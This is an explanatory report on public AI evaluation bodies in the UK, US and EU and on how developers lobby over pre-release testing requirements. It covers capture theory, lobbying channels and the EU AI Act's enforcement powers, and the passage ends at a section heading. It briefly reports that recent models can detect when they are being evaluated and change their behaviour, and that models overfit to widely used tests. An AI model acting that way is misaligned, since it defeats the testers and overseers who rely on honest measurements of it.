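# Government AI evaluation bodies and industry lobbying over testing requirements

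## What AI evaluation bodies do, and what resisting lobbying means

An AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, or for weak safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that should stop a model from helping with such things. Most of these bodies cannot regulate. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute, a US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the EU AI Office. All three were set up after ChatGPT had made advanced AI a concern for governments.

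Most evaluation bodies have no power to make a developer hand over a model before release. They test what companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agree to show them. A testing requirement would change that by giving developers a binding duty to test a model or let someone else test it. Developers lobby over whether such duties should exist and what they should contain.

### A test before release

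Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model before its developer releases it. The American centre does this by agreement with developers, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still contain that information, and testers want to test for it because users may later find a way round the refusal.

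One example of such a test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI published in October 2026 through its partnership with the American centre. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that they cover knowledge, such as a process for making a protein, that can serve a good purpose or a bad one. The test is meant to estimate uplift, the help that a model adds to what its user already knows. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported Scale's finding that roughly 30 leading models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best of them about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognised a question as possibly dual-use.

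A tester could run a question set like this twice on an unreleased model, once with the safeguards off to score the model's knowledge and once with them on to see how often it refuses. The tester could not tell from any question set alone whether a score of 67 percent means that a novice could make a weapon.

### Evaluators and regulators

An evaluator measures, while a regulator can also compel companies to act. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI-based medical devices before they reach the market, and afterwards it can issue recalls, require new labels and withdraw its authorisation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six ways of governing AI, rates the FDA's accountability regime as strong, in large part because of these powers. In American car regulation, one agency does both jobs: it crash-tests cars and publishes the data, and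 it also sets national safety standards.

By contrast, when the British institute began, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions, and that its tests would not aim to designate any system as safe. If the institute finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it cannot stop the release.

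The UK government launched the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team, and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which initially asked it to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public on a voluntary basis. The institute now describes itself as a research organisation that tests leading systems before and after release, and it says its "privileged access" comes from working closely with the companies. This access is valuable, but the companies could withdraw it.

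The American body has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described this as a pivot away from "safety". Lutnick explained the change in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

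The center's tasks hardly changed when it was last renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's list nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI is industry's main US government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also has to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This is an odd task for a tester, and it could put CAISSI on the developers' side in an argument about testing rules abroad.

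The EU AI Office is both evaluator and regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made it part of the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, rather than a separate agency. Its tasks include developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models (those that can serve many different uses), investigating possible breaches of the rules and encouraging codes of practice. It must also support the faster roll-out of trustworthy AI. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, lets the Commission evaluate models, request information and apply sanctions. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that information requests and, where necessary,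 access to models would become mandatory from August 2026.

Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, among others, have institutes of their own, which work mainly as research and testing bodies.

### Six places to weaken a requirement

A testing requirement passes through six stages between a parliament's vote and a model's release: the statute, the detailed rule or standard, the access agreement, the test itself, publication and enforcement. A developer whose lobbying fails at one stage can try again at the next.

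The statute settles which models must be tested, who tests them and whether testing comes before release. A high threshold or a broad exemption weakens the duty from the start. The statute can also give an evaluation body statutory authority, meaning powers that only a new law or a court ruling can remove. In a federal country, preemption can also weaken testing requirements, because federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) describe how two federal banking regulators issued rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s that exempted national banks and federal savings institutions from state mortgage laws.

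Statutes on technical subjects tend to be vague, so somebody has to turn a phrase like "adequate evaluation" into a procedure. In the EU, much of this work happens in codes of practice and technical standards, and the Commission told the AI Office to set up forums where model providers contribute to the codes. Providers know their models best, so excluding them would be foolish. But at this stage a "must" can become a "should" with little public notice, and a clause that lets each developer choose its own test can make the requirement meaningless.

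The access agreement sets the terms on which a tester gets the model, including how many days the tester has, whether it gets the version that will go on sale, and whether it can switch the safeguards off. Where no statute requires testing, access depends on the agreement alone, and its terms can change with politics. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit directives from Lutnick and the White House's AI Action Plan.

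A test can be weak because it is too short, too narrow or too familiar to the models. Max Fenkell, who runs policy at Scale AI, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the subject, and that evaluators therefore need questions no model has seen. Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. A tester short of time or skill will produce a weak test even without lobbying. A government can also leave testing to an independent verification organization, a private assessor that it designates or licenses to check AI systems against set criteria.

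Evaluation bodies can also leave their results unpublished. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says that CAISI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research; Congress began asking why in August. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a chemical weapon is itself a hazard. Total silence is harder to defend, because it prevents outsiders from knowing whether a developer released a model over the testers' objections.

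The last step is enforcement, when a regulator fines a company, orders it to fix a fault, or takes its product off the market. CAISI and UK AISI cannot impose these sanctions. A regulator that can may still not use them, which is much harder to notice than a repeal of its powers.

### Lobbying, capture and salience

Lobbying is an interested party's attempt to persuade lawmakers or officials to make, change or apply a rule in its favour. It includes meetings, replies to consultations, draft clauses, campaign money and advertising. Most of it is legal, and some is useful because officials learn things from it that they could not easily learn elsewhere.

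Lobbying can lead to regulatory capture, which is a much more serious charge. Carpenter and Moss, a political scientist and an economic historian at Harvard, define capture as a result or process in which an industry deliberately turns its regulation, "in law or application", consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Older theories dealt mainly with firms that used regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms make a rule less strict or less costly than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend, whether when it is written, applied or enforced. Corrosive capture is the more likely danger for testing requirements, and it can occur at any of the six stages.

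Capture can also be weak or strong. It is weak when the public still gains from the regulation, but less than it should, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with the policy and the agency completely replaced.

An industry can influence its regulator through open or implied bribes, or through threats of political or legal retaliation. A subtler route is the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees. Another is information capture, in which an industry gains influence because the regulator depends on, or is overwhelmed by, the information the industry supplies. Officials may also come to think like the industry people they meet every week, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture.

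Political salience is how much the public cares about an issue compared with other issues. If voters have an opinion on AI testing but give it no weight when they vote, the issue has low salience.

### What would count as proof

People who follow regulation tend to see capture wherever a rule pleases an industry. Carpenter and Moss think this far too easy. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

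1. a model of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute it and perhaps prove it wrong;
2. a shift of policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither benefit to the industry nor motive proves capture by itself. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney predicted that the commission supervising the railroads would grow more inclined to take their view as it aged. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture. The book chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) applies the same caution to statistics, arguing that a correlation between an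 agency's decisions and an industry's wishes may reflect ordinary representation, or a point on which the industry and the public want the same thing.

Carpenter and Moss accept that the standard's requirement to show intent may cause them to miss real cases, since firms rarely write down that they mean to harm the public. Even the old US regulation of airline entry, which they consider perhaps the closest American case to full proof, falls short on the industry's action and intent. They call measuring the public interest a problem "as old as democracy itself", and do not choose between majority votes and economic welfare as the measure. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, finds no accepted standard for whether slightly weakening a single rule or skipping a single inspection is enough to count as capture. These difficulties are good reasons to use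 the word "capture" sparingly, but not to lower the standard of proof.

A developer may oppose a test for good reasons. Testing costs money and can delay a release. Handing over an unreleased model with its safeguards off exposes trade secrets and creates a target for theft. Confidentiality is a serious enough concern that CAISI worked with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to keep data confidential during evaluations. The test may also be bad. The British government wrote in 2023 that evaluations may fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to establish that safeguards work. A company that makes the same point in a consultation may be right, even if it is acting in its own interest.

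Support from industry needs the same care, because large firms sometimes welcome a rule that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

CAISSI's silence may well be bad for the public, but without evidence that a developer sought it, it is not yet a case of capture under this standard. Critics fear that someone could alter or suppress the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. The Associated Press established, from two former officials who spoke anonymously, that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. OpenAI, meanwhile, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

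Claims that a body has resisted lobbying deserve equal suspicion. A requirement's survival proves little if nobody seriously attacked it. The record has to show that someone tried to weaken the requirement, that the body had some real choice in the matter, and that the requirement kept its substance in practice as well as on paper. If officials rewrite a test because a developer has shown that it measures the wrong thing, they have not given in. UK AISI and CAISI have no binding requirement to defend, so for them resistance means getting models early enough to test them properly, choosing the tests themselves, and publishing results that a developer would rather keep quiet.

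### Two explanations

One possible explanation for why some bodies resist lobbying better than others is institutional capacity, meaning the legal powers, independence, staff, expertise and money a body has to do its work. On this view, a body with statutory duties, its own experts and a secure budget can maintain a requirement even when nobody outside is paying attention. The other explanation is salience, or how much the public cares about the issue. On this view, officials and politicians stand firm while voters care, and the industry regains what it lost once attention moves on, however well equipped the body is.

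The two explanations predict different outcomes for a strong body in a quiet year and for a weak body during a scandal, so these cases could help tell them apart, but they are hard to find. A disaster tends to raise public attention and bring new powers and money at the same time, and a capable body that publishes an alarming result can create the attention that later protects it. Government testing of advanced AI is only about three years old, and public attention has been high for nearly all of that time. The regulators of aircraft, drugs, oil drilling, nuclear power and finance have been through several cycles of public alarm and fading attention, so their histories are more likely to include such cases.

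## How developers influence testing requirements

A handful of developers bear the expense and delay of testing AI systems before release. Everyone else benefits from the accidents that testing prevents, but each person gains only a little, and nobody can identify those accidents afterwards. Economists have long expected such contests to favour the smaller group, because each of its members has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist and the average voter does not.

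### Favours and free labour

The economist George Stigler built a theory of regulation on this imbalance in 1971. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both in exchange for rules that suit it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) quotes Stigler's best-known conclusion, that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape any new rules for AI, and would rather leave AI to courts applying the general law of harm, contract and fraud.

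People who watch AI lobbying mostly fear that it will lead to weak rules or none, whereas Stigler was thinking mainly of firms that use regulation to shut out competitors. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), found this fear in most of the 17 interviews they held with policy experts in January and February 2024. Only three interviewees discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the idea irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. An AI developer is therefore more likely to want politicians to set a high threshold or grant an exemption than to create a barrier to entry.

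Stigler's exchange assumes that the politician would have acted differently without the payment. Yet lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if their job were to buy votes or change minds. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explained this in 2006 by describing lobbying as a "legislative subsidy". Legislators have to cover many subjects with few staff, so a lobbyist who provides analysis, draft text and news of how colleagues are likely to vote lets an ally do much more work on an issue. The side with the better-equipped allies therefore gets more done, even if no legislator changes their mind.

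Model testing suits this kind of subsidy well, because an official who already doubts the case for mandatory tests may not know how to define an advanced model more narrowly, while a developer's lawyer does. Sometimes the company pays for the labour directly. One academic told Wei and colleagues that some government roles depend on outside funding, and a former congressional staffer said that extra technical expertise in an office sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because companies have bought leniency, or because people who understand the technology notice when a strict bill would not work.

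### What the experts counted

The interviewers showed each expert a list of channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. The table's last column shows how many interviews identified each channel as important. The researchers did not connect the channels to the stages of a testing requirement, so the middle columns are inferences from how each channel works.

| Channel | What the developer supplies | What the official gains | Stages most exposed | Interviews (of 17) |
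|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | A definition of the problem, ready-made standards | A starting point on a hard subject | Statute, detailed rule | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meetings, briefings, proposed wording | Arguments, and a sense of what industry will accept | Statute, detailed rule | 13 |
| Academic capture | Grants, computing power, advisory posts | Expertise that looks independent | Detailed rule, test | 10 |
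| Information management | Selected facts about a model | A partial view of a system outsiders cannot inspect | Access agreement, test | 9 |
| Status | The company of admired founders and engineers | Prestige and reassurance | Statute | 7 |
| Media capture | Stories and access for journalists | Public cover for a lenient position | Statute, publication | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | Help with re-election, social standing | Statute | 4 |
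| Procedural obstruction | Delay, for example in standards bodies | Nothing | Detailed rule | 1 |
| Information overload | More material than staff can read | Very little | Detailed rule | 1 |

These numbers indicate how many experts had noticed a channel, but don't measure how much it changed. The sample was small, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviews also took place before any rules for such models were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the experts had little to say about enforcement. Several expected people to move between government and industry more often once there were rules to interpret. Most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence it had.

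Interviewees described ordinary advocacy through private meetings, panels and dinners. According to figures one interviewee cited, industry accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that high-level members of the European Commission held in 2023. In Washington, 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI that year had industry clients. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European interviewees thought that an association's largest members have more say over its position. An official may therefore take an association's position as the view of the whole industry when it is mainly the view of a few firms.

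### Deciding what the argument is about

Agenda-setting came up most often in the interviews. A company that persuades lawmakers to focus on beating China has less need to argue about the length of a test. Interviewees regularly heard arguments about competition with China, along with claims that safety and innovation conflict. Some companies also try to confine the discussion to engineering details. The former staffer compared this to disputing military strategy with generals who control all the statistics, where even a good argument feels like a losing one.

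Developers can also influence requirements by setting their own testing policies before governments act. Anthropic and other companies have published safety frameworks that state what they will test for and what they will do if a model reaches a given level of capability. Officials who need a detailed rule quickly can copy these frameworks. Copying may be efficient, and some of the frameworks contain real commitments. But a company does not have to change anything to meet a requirement copied from its existing practice. The former staffer suspected that some large firms support regulation for this reason, since it would raise competitors' spending to their level without increasing their own.

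Legislative hearings give developers the same opportunity in public. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Legislators were first forming a view of the subject, and the participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. They used shared stories about technological progress to support particular kinds of regulation, and presented alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Leach did not try to measure whether the hearings changed any senator's vote.

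Developers can lobby to change who a statute requires to test without opposing the testing requirement itself. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues of attempts to move duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them, and to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Other attempts concern open-source models, which anyone can download. Yew and Judge (2025) report in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that Google asked the EU in 2021 to make clear that open-source software fell outside the Act, and that the final text exempts openly licensed AI systems unless they belong to certain categories, such as high-risk systems. This does not prove that Google's request produced the exemption, because many researchers and small firms wanted it too.

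Developers can also have good reasons to ask for a higher threshold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover far more models, including those of small companies that may be unable to comply. Regulators could address this by adjusting the threshold over time or, as Ball prefers, by applying the duty to large firms rather than large models, though neither change would help a developer that only wants to avoid testing.

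### Information that officials cannot get elsewhere

Officials who cannot inspect a model themselves have to rely on the people who built it. This dependence is one of two routes to information capture. The other is receiving more material than officials can review.

An American agency usually makes a rule by publishing a proposal, inviting written comments from anyone, and considering those comments before issuing the final version. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued that well-resourced participants gain an advantage in this process from the sheer volume of technical information they submit.

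If AI companies worked this way, their comments should cite a lot of evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. The researchers collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI (a docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information). They dropped near-duplicates and comments under two pages, most of which came from individuals, leaving 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant.

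In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, which suggests that firms leave legal arguments to their associations. Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 produced more than half of all self-citations, and these included 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses.

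These findings are evidence against the view that industry studies overwhelm agencies, and only one expert mentioned overload in the interviews. But the study narrows the information-capture thesis and does not refute it. The researchers held comment length constant, which removed the effect of volume, Wagner's main concern. A company that files five long comments still sends more than a university that files one short one, however much each cites per page. The researchers also excluded appended reports. A citation count also misses what a company says about its own model without citing anything, which officials need most and can check least.

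In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied whose comments change American rules. Tran and colleagues summarise their work and related studies as showing that agencies respond to comments, and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. Earlier studies had found little sign of this. A more recent study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change, and that agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. None of this research concerned AI testing, and Tran and colleagues could not measure influence because many of their dockets had not yet led to a rule. It remains possible that business comments contain less evidence but have more effect.

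A larger gap is that a docket contains only what people submit to it. In 2026 the White House invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to a briefing on a new framework for evaluating advanced models, under which developers could voluntarily submit a model up to 30 days before release. Techdirt, citing Axios, reported that the government did not plan to publish the framework. A briefing is not lobbying, and the companies may have asked for nothing, but outsiders could not tell whether they had, and could not comment on a framework they had not seen.

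Influence through model access is even harder to trace. A developer that gives UK AISI or CAISI a model to test can shape the result by withholding information. Interviewees raised this kind of information management in nine of the 17 interviews, with examples such as how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with earlier models. Publishing results might expose the gaps, but Yew and Judge cite 2025 reporting that UK AISI often kept its results private, giving security and intellectual property as its reasons. Dependence on the developer is therefore a more serious problem for an evaluation body than a large number of comments.

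### What the money shows

Federal filings show that the newer developers have quickly expanded their lobbying in Washington. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, a quarterly record for each at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million, respectively, in the second quarter. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

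The older technology companies still spend far more. Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying from January to March, according to an analysis by Issue One, a political reform group, reported in Fortune (2026). That is about twice what Anthropic spent in half a year. Eleven large technology companies together spent $20 million in the same three months. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from lobbying on AI in 2025, and that their fourth-quarter income was 38 percent higher than a year earlier.

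None of these totals shows how much was spent on lobbying about testing. Meta lobbies on social media as well as AI. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other things. Its lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Department of Commerce, where CAISI sits. The filings also don't distinguish money spent seeking strict standards from money spent seeking lax ones.

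Spending totals also capture little of what a chief executive can achieve in person. The clearest recent example concerns chips rather than tests. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for this for months and cultivated a close relationship with the president. They also relay a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents had spent months investigating one of Nvidia's customers for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. The order of events doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer, but the episode shows that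 a company can reach the department responsible for CAISSI at a high level about an active case.

Campaign money acts earlier, by influencing who is elected to write the statute. Experts in only four of the 17 interviews in 2024 considered donations and gifts an important channel, though another expert expected them to become one. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Such an announcement can influence legislators before the firm spends anything, because they may fear facing a well-funded opponent. By May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) was describing a contest over AI rules worth "hundreds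 of millions of dollars", including but not limited to lobbying.

Donations are hard to interpret even when the sums are public. Donors tend to back candidates who already agree with them or who are going to win anyway, so a favorable vote afterwards proves little. Politicians a company has cultivated can also lose office. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised wide-ranging investigations into technology companies. Nvidia has since been looking for Democratic lobbyists.

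### Moving the decision, or leaving

A developer that expects to lose in one legislature can try to move the decision to another, which in the United States usually means asking Congress to preempt state laws. A reasonable argument for preemption is that fifty different testing regimes would cost a great deal and might not make anyone safer than one good regime. A federal law that displaces every state rule on the subject sets a ceiling, so states cannot add a stronger test even if Congress passes a weak one or none at all. If the law displaces only weaker state rules, it sets a floor, and a developer gains little by moving the fight to Washington. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November 2026 that one of the two sponsors of a federal AI bill was rewriting it to preempt only less stringent state laws, and that her Republican co-author had not signed on.

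Decisions about testing requirements can also move from a legislature to a technical committee. One interviewee suspected some companies of deliberately delaying the bodies that write AI standards. If a law applies only once a standard exists, delaying the standard by a year has the same effect as exempting developers for a year, and few voters will hear about it.

Where testing is voluntary, a developer has a simpler option. It can stop sending models. Even without a threat, staff at an evaluation body who want to publish an embarrassing result or ask for two more weeks of testing can foresee that the next model might arrive late, with less access, or not at all. That risk puts pressure on them when they negotiate access, run tests and publish results. This pressure leaves almost no evidence, because requests that staff decide not to make are not recorded. Wei and colleagues left private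 threats out of their discussion because they considered them less relevant to the United States, so their interviews cannot show whether such threats are rare.

Under a binding requirement, a developer that refuses testing cannot sell its model and loses the customers in that market. The larger the market, the less believable a threat to refuse, so the EU has more leverage than a single American state or a small country. But a government that wants its businesses to have the newest models also loses if a developer stays away, and officials may soften a rule rather than risk that. Companies could also release a model first and argue about the rules later. One economist in the interviews compared this to Uber, which disrupted the taxi commissions and left them to legalise it.

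### Developers who ask for regulation

Developers want different rules. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced AI models. Companies that sell access to closed models have less use for such exceptions. Some developers ask for regulation, and the experts disagreed about why. One thought that certain companies put public safety first. Others suspected that companies wanted to embarrass a competitor or write their own existing practices into law.

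A company's public support for regulation is weak evidence that it supports a particular requirement. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company may also support regulation publicly while its trade association lobbies against it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the industry was content with voluntary testing agreements between developers and the US AI Safety Institute, but that large parts of it then fought SB 1047 "with all their might". It says the bill would have required only basic documentation and review of a narrow class of models.

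Yew and Judge offer an explanation of how a company can support testing while resisting a testing requirement. In their own safety frameworks, developers present evaluations as rigorous. Anthropic, for example, describes them as providing "strong evidence" about what a model can do. When a legislature proposes a binding rule, the same companies stress that the science is young. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of evaluating AI risk was "nascent" and that public effort should go into maturing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in response to SB 1047 that this nascency was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In Yew and Judge's account, the research that follows makes voluntary testing look more scientific, while binding rules keep being postponed.

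Developers have a good answer to part of this criticism. Testing can be both "rigorous" and "nascent" because a test can be strong evidence that a model can do something but poor evidence that it cannot. If a statute had fixed the test questions in 2024, those tests would now measure very little. Amodei also saw benefits in government pushing companies to develop the science. Yew and Judge, who rely largely on public statements, show that companies can use the argument that testing is nascent to delay regulation, but they do not show that any company used it in bad faith or that it changed a law.

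Immature methods are a reason to let evaluators revise their questions every few months, but not to let a developer decide whether anyone tests the model at all. A law could require developers to give evaluators access to an unreleased model, with enough time and with the safeguards off, without specifying which questions to ask. A developer's support for testing is most valuable when it covers terms like these, which the developer would otherwise control. Amodei's objection to prescriptive legislation is compatible with such a law, though it does not commit Anthropic to supporting one.

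## What the law lets an evaluator demand

If a developer refuses to give an evaluation body its next model, officials in Washington and London can ask again, complain to a minister, or test the public version once the model goes on sale. Officials in Brussels can start a procedure that may end in a fine or a recall, though the model may be on the market long before then. A bill now before the US Congress would make the developer wait for a government review, unless the government missed its deadline.

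### Access by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the American centre since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described these five as all the major American frontier labs. Meta was not among them, and no law required it to join.

The new agreements give testers versions of models with reduced safeguards and the option of working in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Classified testing is especially useful for assessing weapons risks, because evaluators can check a model's answers against secret material that they could never send to a developer's servers. The 2024 agreements also covered joint research on reducing risks.

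If a developer refuses anyway, the centre can do little more than repeat its request and report the refusal to the Commerce Secretary, and the developer can still release the model on the planned day. The centre can then buy access like any other customer, but the safeguards will be on and the terms of service may forbid the attacks it wants to try. Late access can hinder testing almost as much as a refusal. A tester who receives a model three days before launch has time to run a standard set of questions, but not to spend weeks looking for a way round the safeguards.

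Once developers release an open-weight model, which anyone can download, they can withhold less from evaluators. The American centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without needing the company's permission. But a warning based on tests done after release comes too late to prevent the release, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

UK AISI is in the same legal position, and its early history shows that developers can fail to keep their promises. Several developers agreed to government testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading ones had not let the British institute test their models before release. Access then improved without any new law. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.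 Cases like the one Politico found rarely become public, since neither government has to announce that a developer sent a model late or with something missing. The lack of reported disputes since then is therefore only weak evidence that access has been good.

The US government can also put pressure on developers with powers unrelated to testing. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026 requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways round their safeguards. Mills calls this the first direct use of American export controls on a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Lieu's office, also mentions White House clampdowns on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Three months before the letter, the Pentagon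 had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because it refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons, but Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement.

A developer that depends on export licences and government contracts has good reason to cooperate with testers, whatever its agreement says. This gives evaluators little assurance, because they do not control the licences or contracts, and the politicians who do may use that power over a quarrel unrelated to any test result.

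### What Brussels can do after a refusal

The EU's AI Act puts duties on a model's provider, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", mainly those trained with computing power above a set threshold. Article 55 requires providers to test these models themselves, including through simulated attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that it will, so the AI Office may hear of a model before its release.

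If the AI Office wants more than the provider has offered, it can go through these steps:

1. **Information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request sets a deadline and warns of fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.
2. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It must consult the board of member states' representatives first. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work.
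3. **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines.** Under Article 101, a provider that refuses any of these requests risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

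The fine makes a "request" for access close to an order. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million by refusing.

A provider that has met its own duties doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. It can start selling before the office has tested the model or even read its paperwork. The power to evaluate starts to matter when officials suspect a problem, and using it takes time. Since developers replace their leading models every few months, the AI Office could finish evaluating a model after its provider has stopped selling it. The evaluation might still support a fine, but it would come too late to protect anyone from that model.

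The Commission has been able to enforce these rules against providers only since 2 August 2026. That is too short a time for a contested refusal to have gone through preliminary findings, a hearing, a fine and a court ruling, so the powers have not yet been fully tested. An earlier dispute shows how a statutory duty differs from a promise. In July 2025, Meta declined to sign the code of practice that the Commission had arranged for general-purpose models, but the Act still applied to it, and it had to find another way to show that it complied. A developer that leaves an agreement with the American centre has no such remaining duty.

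### Writing the American centre into law

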